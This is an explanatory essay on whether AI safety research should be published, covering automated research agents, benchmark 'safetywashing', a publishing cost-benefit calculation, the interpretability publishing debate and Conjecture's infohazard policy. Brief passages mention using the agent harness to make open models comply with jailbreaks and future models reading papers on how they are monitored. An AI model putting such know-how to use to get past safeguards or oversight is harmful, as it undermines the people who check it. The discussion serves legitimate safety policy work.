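Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They took the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting when data has changed in a way that could mislead a model. The agents, which ran on Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

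Both rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented machines and running hundreds of experiments, and the authors found their initial hypotheses reasonable. But the agents then gave up on good ideas after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing direction, and both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that model used up its budget in just over two days.

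Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The results are from mid-2026 and may not hold for long, and the team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models.

In the August study, people had already chosen the failures, the benchmarks and the rules. Someone who downloads the harness gets agents that are good at improving a given score, which is only part of what a researcher does. That limits the risk, but it is unclear by how much. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving well-defined scores.

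Alignment may depend more on open-ended work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many important alignment tasks are hard to supervise. People and agents could both miss the same systematic errors, leaving a developer confident that a model was aligned when it wasn't. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. If they are right, a general research harness helps capabilities more than alignment, whatever its makers intended. The ten failures are decent evidence that some alignment work can be scored too, but they were chosen because benchmarks for them existed.

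### What a public copy adds

Anthropic already has the harness, and its closest rivals probably have something comparable. OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Outsiders can't verify much of this, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that it is missing from the 81-page system card. Still, a company that already uses its models this way has little to learn from a public loop that trains small models for half an hour at a time.

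Universities and smaller developers gain more. Each agent uses about $4 of model time per hour, so running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the graphics chips. Most of them can't afford the larger runs. In one, twelve agents with eight high-end chips each spent a week improving a 72-billion-parameter model, which took about 16,000 chip-hours. Some smaller developers will use the harness to improve their products. A malicious user could also reverse the score and have the agents look for ways to make an open model comply with jailbreaks.

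The argument for releasing the loop anyway is that alignment research has to keep up with AI development. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that frontier models now contribute to developing their successors, and asks whether they can speed up alignment research as much. But Anthropic could have served much of that purpose by releasing the benchmark suites, the checks for side effects and the winning methods without the loop. The suites took careful human work because the team inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each candidate benchmark. A basic loop is easier to rebuild, so safety groups would have lost fairly little without Anthropic's version, and withholding it would hardly have slowed a capable developer.

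## Can a safety contribution be measured apart from a capability contribution?

Researchers can measure whether a method makes a model safer and whether it also makes the model more capable. They can also check whether a safety benchmark mostly tracks capability. But they can't use these tests to measure what other people will do with an idea once it is public, which is what most of the disagreement about publishing is about.

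### Reporting both effects

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that anyone claiming a safety improvement should report the changes in both a safety metric and a metric that tracks general capability. The safety metric could be how well a model spots unusual inputs, and the capability metric could be accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test.

If a method raises both safety and capability scores, the researcher has to ask how much of the safety gain would have come from the extra capability anyway. More accurate image models, for example, tend to be better at detecting unusual inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of detection. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two of detection has not improved the balance between safety and capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that some methods do improve it, raising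 detection with little change in accuracy.

They also wrote the X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire for researchers to fill in about their safety papers. It asks whether the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, including efficiency, reasoning, helpfulness and "executing clear instructions". For a paper on RLHF, the answer would be yes for several of these. Another question asks researchers to describe a way their work could hasten general capabilities. This is the most relevant question for someone deciding whether to publish, but the answer only describes a possible effect and doesn't measure it.

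All of this was voluntary advice. Two years later, a group that included Hendrycks and Mazeika still only recommended that new safety evaluations report their relationship to capabilities. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposed a code of practice with a scoring rubric that conferences, funders and laboratories could adopt. The code mainly addresses whether outsiders can check a safety claim. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent check of its central result.

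Readers therefore can't assume that a safety paper reports its effect on capabilities. Researchers who look for this effect can also miss it, as happened at first in Anthropic's study of automated researchers.

### How "Safetywashing" scores a benchmark

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether better scores on a safety benchmark reflect anything beyond a more capable model. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. A company might do this for publicity, or a researcher to win a safety grant, and neither has to be acting in bad faith.

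The researchers first ran 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered areas such as school maths, medical questions and common sense. The results form a table $B$ with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that benchmarks with more spread-out scores wouldn't count for more.

Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most. If $w_j$ is the weight on benchmark $j$, the capability score of model $i$ is

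$$c_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, w_j$$

With only two benchmarks that tend to rise together, both weights would be about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on both would score 1.41. In the actual data, a single score calculated this way captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models, so models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others.

The last step is to compare the capability score with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. If no models tie, it is

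$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 100% if the two orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

Here is a small example. The capability scores are from Ren and colleagues, but the two safety tests and all their results are invented.

| Model | Capability score (rank) | Invented test A (rank) | Invented test B (rank) |
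|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.85 (1) | 81 (2) | 58 (4) |
| Llama-3 70B | 4.58 (2) | 84 (1) | 71 (2) |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.10 (3) | 70 (3) | 49 (5) |
| Llama-2 7B | −1.86 (4) | 62 (4) | 80 (1) |
| Gemma-1.1 2B | −4.07 (5) | 55 (5) | 64 (3) |

For test A, only the top two models swap places. The squared rank differences add up to 2, and the correlation is $1 - 12/120$, or 90%. For test B they add up to 26, which gives −30%. A developer could do well on test A just by training a bigger model, but that wouldn't help with test B.

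The correlation depends only on how the models rank, so it can be 100% even if the best model scores 61 on a test and the worst scores 60. Nobody could advertise much progress on such a test. A reader made roughly this point in a comment on *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, a post that accompanied the paper, and suggested also reporting how much scores vary between models.

### Which benchmarks track capability?

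Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability. They treat a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, they note that the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
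|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Classifying photographs that fool image models | 97.9% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising strong AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −28.4% |
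| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on ImageNet-A, a robustness test for image models, are compared with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Another robustness test, which uses tiny, deliberate changes to the pixels, had a correlation of −41.8%. The best argument for measuring instead of relying on intuition is that people give much the same reasons for working on both, so it would have been hard to guess which problem ordinary progress would solve.

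The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of topic. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often use the Brier score for this, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$\underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p$ is how often it is right at that confidence, and the full score averages over all confidence levels. A hypothetical model whose confidence is always 60% and who is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another whose confidence is always 80% but is right 95% of the time is badly calibrated, yet it scores 0.07, which is much better. When Ren and colleagues compared language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while a metric based on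 the calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues conclude that WMDP, at the bottom of the table, isn't prone to safetywashing because stronger models tend to score worse on it. But a correlation of −87.5% still ties the score closely to capability. A developer could get an excellent WMDP score by releasing a model that knows very little about anything. To show progress, the developer has to remove the dangerous knowledge and keep the rest, so it also has to report a capability score.

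### Later tests of the method

The general finding has held up fairly well. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to capability tests than to other tests of the same safety topic. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

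One of Desai and colleagues' examples is BBQ, a test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it is bad at reasoning. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

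Later research found that benchmarks with the same scoring format tend to rank models alike, whatever they are supposed to measure. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, two tests ranked models more alike if both used a language model as the judge than if both tested the same thing. This could affect the results of "Safetywashing". Many of its 12 capability benchmarks are multiple choice, as are QuALITY and the version of TruthfulQA it used, while its jailbreak tests score free-form answers. The format may therefore explain some of the difference in how strongly these tests correlate with capabilities. It can't explain all of it, because MT-Bench also uses a language model as the judge and still had a correlation of 78.7%.

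Another weakness is that a benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on how many models are tested and which metric the researcher picks. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model decides whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe had an 85% correlation with scores on MMLU, a knowledge test. Across 20 models, the correlation fell to 16%. A metric that also counts the unsafe records a model caught had a 71% correlation with MMLU across the same 20 models.

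"Safetywashing" used only 26 chat models. By a standard approximation, a measured correlation of 40% across 26 independent models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 1% to 68%. The models weren't fully independent, because several came from the same developers. The correlations near 90% are reliable enough, but the 40% cutoff separates benchmarks much less clearly than it appears to.

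Safety is also not a single quantity that can be compared with capability. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for common factors behind eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained only 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests were usually worse at answering harmless ones that looked harmful. A method can therefore raise one safety score while lowering another, without any change in capability.

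### What a correlation leaves open

A benchmark can correlate highly with capability and still measure a real safety property, since more capable models may really be more truthful. The accompanying post concludes that safety researchers should leave such problems to ordinary progress and work on the ones that scale won't solve. That seems right as a way to choose projects, provided the benchmark captures the property people care about. A test of common misconceptions may not capture honesty, because a model can know every misconception and still lie.

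The post also expresses hope for training techniques that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If every developer adopted a jailbreak defence that worked better in stronger models, scores on jailbreak tests would start to track capability. The method would then flag those tests as open to safetywashing, even though the correlation came from a real safety improvement. The correlations can also shift without such a breakthrough. TruthfulQA was less tied to capability in weaker models, and the authors expected sycophancy to change in the same way.

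Even when stronger models are safer, capability may not be the cause, since a developer that can afford to train a strong model can usually afford more safety training too. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on who made them. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero. The study included only a few models from each developer, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer's choices matter a lot for safety.

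A low correlation is even less useful for deciding what to publish. It means that stronger models don't automatically score better on the test, but a method for improving the score could still help a capabilities team. A cure for sycophancy, for example, would also make a chatbot easier to sell, even though sycophancy gets worse as models get stronger and so looks like an ideal problem for safety researchers. A paper on jailbreaks might describe a new attack, and the low correlation doesn't help predict how many people will use it.

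Reporting a method's effects on both safety and capability doesn't solve this either. The induction-heads paper would have reported no effect on capability, and the H3 team would still have drawn on its finding.

### A publishing calculation

Someone deciding whether to release a piece of work needs to estimate how the world will differ if they do. Let $S_1$ be the safety progress that follows if they release it and $S_0$ the progress that follows if they don't, with $C_1$ and $C_0$ as the same quantities for capabilities. The net value of releasing is

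$$V = (S_1 - S_0) - h\,(C_1 - C_0)$$

The weight $h$ is the harm from one month of extra capability progress, measured in months of safety progress. Setting $h = 1$ gives the head-start calculation from the discussion of differential technological development. Someone who thinks governments badly need time to prepare would set $h$ higher, and someone who thinks faster AI is mostly good would set it near or below zero.

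Suppose a team has built a tool that detects when a model is hiding its reasoning. The following numbers are invented. They represent the progress the idea causes over the next two years, taking into account that someone else might discover it.

| | If released | If withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety progress | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Capability progress | 1.5 months | 1 month | 0.5 months |

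With $h = 3$, the value of releasing is $4 - 3 \times 0.5$, or +2.5 months, so the team should publish. This result depends heavily on the "withheld" column. If another group were about to publish the same tool next month, the two columns would be nearly equal and the decision would hardly matter, however much the tool eventually helped. Christiano and his critics disagreed about this same issue when they argued over whether someone else would have developed RLHF.

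Now suppose that the half-month is only the usual result. There is also a 5% chance that the paper contains the seed of a much better architecture, and that releasing it brings capabilities forward by 24 months. The expected difference in capability progress becomes

$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.05 \times 24 = 1.675 \text{ months}$$

and the value of releasing falls to $4 - 3 \times 1.675$, or about −1.0. The team should now keep the tool to itself, even though publishing would turn out well 19 times out of 20.

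This argument against publishing also applies to safety. If there is also a 5% chance that the tool brings safety forward by 30 months instead of four, the expected safety gain rises to 5.3 months and the net effect becomes slightly positive again, at +0.3. It isn't obvious which of these unlikely outcomes is more probable for a typical interpretability paper.

Benchmarks can help with the ordinary entries in this calculation. A team can measure how its tool changes a model's safety and capability scores, and check whether better models would have fixed the problem anyway. But it can't use a benchmark to estimate the 5% chance of a breakthrough. If the long shot on safety is left out, the answer changes sign when that chance is about 3.5%, and nobody can tell a 3% chance from a 5% one. A colleague who accepted every other number but put the chance at 1% would get +1.8, which favors publishing.

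## Should interpretability research be published?

Nobody can measure a paper's later effects in advance, so researchers have mostly argued about them. The fullest argument about interpretability took place in April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post. The H3 paper had alarmed people on Twitter, who saw it as a capability advance that came out of safety work. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), by the alignment researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, sets out both sides and includes statements from colleagues, who disagreed with one another.

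### Why publish at all?

Hobbhahn and Chan start from the likely difficulty of alignment. If solving it takes many people combining partial solutions, they need to read each other's work. Secrecy hurts newcomers most, because private drafts circulate among people who already know one another, while a published paper can get an unknown researcher noticed by an employer or funder. Researchers also check results more carefully when they know strangers will read them. Interpretability is less speculative than most alignment work, so it suits academic conferences, where it can reach people who have never heard of alignment.

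Hobbhahn and Chan worry mainly about capabilities, but they list some smaller risks too. If researchers publish a test for deception, developers may train against it, so they suggest keeping some tests in reserve. Future models might also read about how people check them. That was speculative in 2023, but Anthropic's automated researchers now start each run with a literature search, which can find papers on monitoring as easily as any others.

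Publication is also permanent, whereas a team that holds a result back can still release it later. This favours waiting when in doubt, although waiting holds up other safety researchers if they need the result now.

Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few publishing decisions to account for most of the impact. Most findings have little effect, while a few, like the original Transformer paper, change the whole field. A researcher who has published a few minor results without harm therefore can't assume that a major one will be harmless too. Benefits are just as uneven, so this doesn't favour either publishing or withholding, but researchers should reserve most of their caution for the rare major result.

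### Does better understanding help both sides equally?

Hobbhahn and Chan think interpretability is probably useful for capabilities in proportion to how useful it is for alignment. A tool that can show why a model deceives people could plausibly also show why it fails at maths. If so, the lack of capability gains from interpretability up to 2023 may only have meant that the tools were poor.

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who contributed a statement, thinks that detecting deception properly probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand in the programming language C. Nobody is close to that. But he expects that anyone who got there could also make much stronger models, because he sees little sign that current architectures, which he attributes to "not-very-educated guesswork", are near the limit of what hardware and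 data allow.

A commenter on the post makes the same case by analogy. Quantum mechanics doesn't divide neatly into a branch for nuclear reactors and a branch for bombs, and the commenter doubts that the theory of neural networks divides any better. Some insights may help alignment a bit more than capabilities, but people would often find out which ones only years after publication.

All this may be true and still not be a reason for secrecy. Suppose that $u$ is how well people understand neural networks, that safety progress is $au$, and that capability progress is $bu$. With the weight $h$ from the publishing calculation, the net benefit is

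$$au - h\,bu = (a - hb)\,u$$

Better understanding increases the magnitude of this number but can't change its sign. So if publishing today's weak results does more good than harm, publishing much stronger ones would too, unless $h$ rises as AI gets more dangerous.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, reaches a different answer. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he supports interpretability research, and he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But if it ever succeeds enough to matter, he expects researchers to come across serious capability improvements before they learn enough to make AI safe. They would need to be working in private before they came across those improvements.

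Soares gives no evidence for this order of events, and there isn't much on either side. Stephen Casper, who also contributed a statement to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, points out that techniques for making a network more interpretable usually make it perform worse. He thinks it may be especially important to publish those techniques. That is reassuring about interpretable designs, but less so about insights like induction heads, which other people can build into their own designs.

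The record could also change as models grow. Designers have mostly improved architectures by trial and error. A commenter on Soares's essay relays the argument that this gets more expensive with larger models, so designers may start looking to interpretability for ideas. The H3 and Hyena teams did roughly that, although they also showed that designers can still test many ideas on toy tasks that need little compute.

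Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, agreed in 2023 that the two benefits were probably correlated, but he wanted to go "full steam ahead" on publishing. He thought it was worth asking only whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. Tracing indirect effects, he thought, was too hard and would paralyse people.

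His question is easy to use, which is a major advantage. But he also named induction heads as an example of the direct effects that concerned him, and it isn't clear that asking his question would have flagged that paper, because the paper clearly added to people's understanding and nobody had built H3 yet.

### Who would use the results?

One commenter thought that Hobbhahn and Chan had listed many small considerations but missed the big one. Far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so, the commenter argued, a published result speeds up interpretability far more in relative terms.

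Suppose 200 people work on interpretability and 20,000 on capabilities (the numbers here are invented). A new tool helps interpretability researchers as much as 20 extra colleagues would, and capabilities researchers as much as 100 would. Capabilities teams gain five times as much in total, but interpretability speeds up by 10% and capabilities by only 0.5%.

The argument holds for tools that save people time, but not for ideas that every capabilities team can use at once. For example, if an architecture makes training 10% cheaper, each team gets the full 10% saving no matter how many teams use it.

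Hobbhahn and Chan rank the risks in a similar order. They consider foundational insights the riskiest, detection methods such as probes less risky, and another example of a known finding very low risk. They advise showing the riskiest work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely.

Nanda favors openness mostly because it helps build the field. Interpretability is hard and there are many places to start, so he wants a large community working on it, including academics who are excited about capabilities. He cares more about what that community admires than about its publication rules, and he would be sad if people gained status by pushing hard to make models better.

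James Payor, who took part in the discussion, doubts that a big public field can avoid this, because much of the prestige would come from people who work on capabilities, and they would give the most to work that helps them. He liked Anthropic's papers on Transformer circuits but thought publishing them had probably been harmful, because the attention they drew also led to Hyena. He would rather recruit through invitation-only workshops.

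Hyena's gains were too small to prove much, but there is better evidence for Payor's worry about incentives. In 2025 Potts urged the field to seek methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement". That is a reasonable goal for a scientist, but it is close to the culture Nanda hoped to avoid.

The effect of drawing researchers into interpretability depends on what they would otherwise work on. A commenter with students at the University of Melbourne wrote that his colleagues already publish many papers that LessWrong might call capabilities work. If he persuaded some of them to work on interpretability, they would drift towards its dual-use parts, but he thinks that would still be progress.

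Two other commenters nearly bet on how useful interpretability is to ordinary engineers. One claimed that if top machine learning people listed the best reading for engineers, the interpretability work of Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, would make the top ten. The other offered an even bet against this, while privately putting the odds at about four to one against. The first then asked for two-to-one odds in his favour, which suggests he wasn't very sure. Such a survey would be cheap and would show more about who uses this research than further argument would.

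### Tools improve because people use them

The best argument against secrecy comes from 1a3orn, a commenter on Soares's essay. He argues that interpretability produces tools as well as insights, and that tools get better because thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix small things. His examples are cars, guns and PyTorch, the open-source library that many researchers use to build neural networks. He thinks people underestimate the harm secrecy does because they picture interpretability as a search for one big insight, which a small group could find in private.

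1a3orn admits that good public tools would probably advance capabilities, but he would accept that. He prefers a world five years on where capabilities are six months further ahead but everyone can look inside their models fairly easily to one where capabilities are six months behind and nobody has the tools.

He may be wrong about the downside, since nothing fixes it at six months. People who looked inside their models would also often do so to make them more capable. But he seems right that tools need many users, and sparse autoencoders are a good example. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out a weakness that he thought many people outside the field had missed. He estimated that a language model running on an autoencoder's reconstruction of its activations performs only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power the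 developer used.

The way most papers reported the damage had made it look small. A model's prediction error falls slowly as developers spend more on training, so a small rise in error can cancel most of the improvement from that spending. Nanda replied that the claim seemed true to him, although he thought converting the error into computing power was hard to do well. Outsiders could have this argument only because the autoencoders and their test results were public. A small private group might have kept trusting its own tools for much longer.

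Bushnaq's criticism also fits his position in 2023, when he said interpretability was too weak to be dangerous or to help much. A year later, he still thought its most popular tool performed poorly.

### Can researchers keep a result to themselves?

Soares would like a network across organizations whose members share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Bushnaq wanted people to start building something like this early, with vetting and at least honour-based confidentiality agreements, because setting it up in a hurry later would take valuable time.

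Many interpretability researchers work for companies that build or sell AI. One participant in the 2023 discussion noted that Anthropic, then the biggest publisher of interpretability research, had made no commitment to avoid advancing capabilities. He guessed that its interpretability team was under a lot of pressure to produce insights useful to the rest of the company. Others doubted this and thought the team chose its own research. Either way, an Anthropic researcher who keeps a result inside the company withholds it from universities and independent safety groups but leaves it available to a leading capabilities developer. Soares's network would need members who can keep results from their own employers, and few employers would agree to that.

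Another commenter on Soares's essay argued that if the researchers most worried about alignment stop sharing their work, the fastest progress will come from teams that share freely and assume that more capable models will be aligned automatically. This applies more to capabilities researchers than to interpretability teams, but a cautious group that stops sharing does lose influence over what everyone else builds.

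Casper would avoid most of these problems earlier, when deciding whether to do the research. He says that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it, because it could still be misused or copied even if kept secret. When people do take on risky work, he wants them to have no financial stake in it. Nanda similarly thought that choosing what to research matters more than deciding whether to publish, since a researcher whose project would do harm if published could probably have picked a better one.

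That is good advice when the risk is visible from the start. It is less useful to someone who sets out to explain in-context learning and ends up with the idea behind a new architecture. And if Bushnaq is right, avoiding risky work means giving up the understanding that alignment needs.

Withholding only findings that pose a specific danger may be more practical than general secrecy. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post made this point with nuclear physics, arguing that physicists had good reason to withhold a particular result that would help someone build a bomb, but that keeping physics secret in general because it might somehow lead to one would have achieved very little. Under this rule, interpretability researchers would withhold a finding when they can describe the stronger model someone could build with it.

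### A test case from October 2026

Hobbhahn and Chan thought that results about how neural networks in general are organised needed the most care. Goodfire published a claim of this kind on 15 October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable as they are, so researchers don't have to untangle a network with a sparse autoencoder before studying it. He calls this a working hypothesis.

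Many researchers had given up on reading neurons directly because so many seemed polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image-recognition model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network runs out of neurons and packs unrelated concepts into the same ones.

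Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made this neuron famous. When he looked at the images again, he decided that they shared a V shape. He said he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it.

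He attributes many other odd neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and then comes to respond to related ones as training continues. One neuron in a language model responded first to "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Researchers originally found almost no readable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata reports in the essay that with later improvements to the architecture, and no change in model size or training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function and roughly 7% have two related ones. He seems to use "pole" for one direction of a neuron's response, positive or negative.

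The most quoted comparison involves GPT-2 XL, an old OpenAI language model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons, while he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample is large enough that the margin of error is only about four percentage points either way.

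But the two figures measure different things. The 1.7% figure matches a count in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, which says that GPT-4 could write a short explanation covering more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 neurons. A neuron can have one main meaning and still fail that test if much of its activity comes from secondary meanings. So the increase from 1.7% to 70% is partly due to a change of standard.

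### What other researchers made of it

Some reactions were ecstatic, and several of the loudest came from OpenAI employees. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes Nanda calling the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He also worried that knowing what each neuron does separately may not reveal what several do together.

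Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. He thinks the essay misleads the public about how far the field has got. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports his criticism and Potts's view that the essay is little more than a hunch.

Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, a language model also has attention and the residual stream, which carries the model's running state from layer to layer. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's own chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says the MLPs, which contain these neurons, are already fairly tractable. He forecasts that researchers will need different tools for the residual stream and for attention.

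Goodfire, which investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, benefits from attention to its research, so some caution about its bolder claims is sensible. The V shape looks convincing, but a claim about trillion-parameter models needs support from the technical companion paper, which was not yet out when the essay appeared.

### Should Goodfire have kept it private?

The reported criticism is about whether the essay is true and how much it matters. Nanda, Hilton and Potts all had objections, but none is reported as saying that Cammarata should have withheld it. In 2023, people worried about publishing much narrower findings.

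The positions from 2023 mostly support publication here too, if people apply them to the essay as it stands:

| Position | What it asks | Likely answer for the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn and Chan | Is the insight foundational? | Yes, if true, so show it to trusted readers first |
| Nanda | Does it directly help capabilities without adding to understanding? | No |
| Soares | Could it significantly advance the most capable models? | Nobody has shown that it could |
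| Bushnaq | Is it deep enough to rebuild a network by hand? | No, so it is fairly safe and of limited help |
| Casper | Would it be too risky to publish? | Probably not, so the work was fine to do |
| 1a3orn | Will other people improve it? | Probably, since critics responded within days |

Only Hobbhahn and Chan's approach might have led to a delay, and a delay might not have kept the news from capabilities developers. One of the excited OpenAI employees, who posts as Roon, wrote that Cammarata had told him about the breakthroughs and had undersold them. Goodfire also couldn't have withheld the evidence about cats and cars, because those images had been public for years and anyone could have noticed the V shape.

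The InceptionV1 result is also a case of capabilities work helping interpretability, which complicates the usual worry that safety work helps capabilities. Designers changed architectures to help deep layers learn better, and according to Cammarata this accidentally made the layers easier to interpret. Some participants in the 2023 discussion had hoped that capabilities would progress towards more understandable models. One old image model is weak evidence for that, though they had even less evidence at the time.

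This line of research has some capability value. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, admires the essay. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, Ball (2026) describes the aim of interpretability as steering models towards "more performant, reliable, and aligned AI". He imagines developers turning down the parts of a model that produce deception or cheating and turning up the good parts. A developer who could do that would presumably also turn up whatever helps with coding.

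Nanda's expectations are more modest than in 2023, when he wrote that if the field stayed as bad at interpretability as it was then, "we should just give up and do something else". His team has since moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems it can solve directly. If his lower expectations are right, most interpretability papers are still too weak for secrecy to be worthwhile.

Whether to publish the companion paper may be a harder decision than whether to publish the essay. Cammarata wants AI agents to study neurons and circuits on a large scale, and the paper is supposed to cover models with up to trillions of parameters. If it comes with working software for labelling the neurons of a model that size, a developer could run it on its own models the same week. Goodfire could publish the evidence and hold the software back for a while, but outsiders would then struggle to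 check whether the 90% figure is real.

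## How do organisations decide what to share?

An organisation that does this kind of research all year often faces choices like Goodfire's about its labelling software. Its staff will often disagree about them, so it needs a procedure. Staff need to know what happens if nobody decides, who makes the final decision, how to reverse a decision, and what happens after a leak.

Few alignment organisations have published a procedure for deciding what to share. The most detailed is the *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) from Conjecture, an AI safety start-up that posted it partly so that other groups could improve on it. MIRI, OpenAI and Anthropic have each made part of their approach public.

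### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture's policy covers only information that could bring AGI closer by advancing capabilities, not information that would merely embarrass the company. Its examples include code, techniques and theories for training networks faster, as well as the fact that Conjecture is using, or is even interested in, a training technique that someone else has already published. Other people may look into a technique if they learn that a serious lab likes it, which is an example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

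Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. Staff can discuss a secret project only with people on a written list, a private one with named groups, such as everyone at Conjecture and one other safety lab, and a public one with anybody. Conjecture prefers to classify whole projects because people lose track of a hundred separate ideas. The company accepts that some harmless information ends up secret as a result.

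Each secret or private project has an "access document" that records who knows about it and which facts they may share more widely. One person, the infohazard coordinator, has access to every project. The coordinator is Connor Leahy, the chief executive, and three colleagues are listed in the order they would succeed him. When a project starts, he and the project leader review what it covers, what people have already written down, who knows about it and who needs to know. Anything that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Any employee can also ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal.

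Conjecture is this strict because a secret gets harder to keep as more people learn it. If each person has a probability $p$ of keeping quiet, and they act independently, the chance that all $n$ of them keep quiet is

$$p^n$$

Conjecture's figures give 30 people who are each 95% reliable only a 21% chance of all keeping a secret, and a 4% chance if each is 90% reliable. The same formula gives five people at 95% a 77% chance, so telling fewer people helps a lot. The risk also compounds over time. If five people each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret in any given year, the chance that it stays secret is 95% after one year and about 61% after ten.

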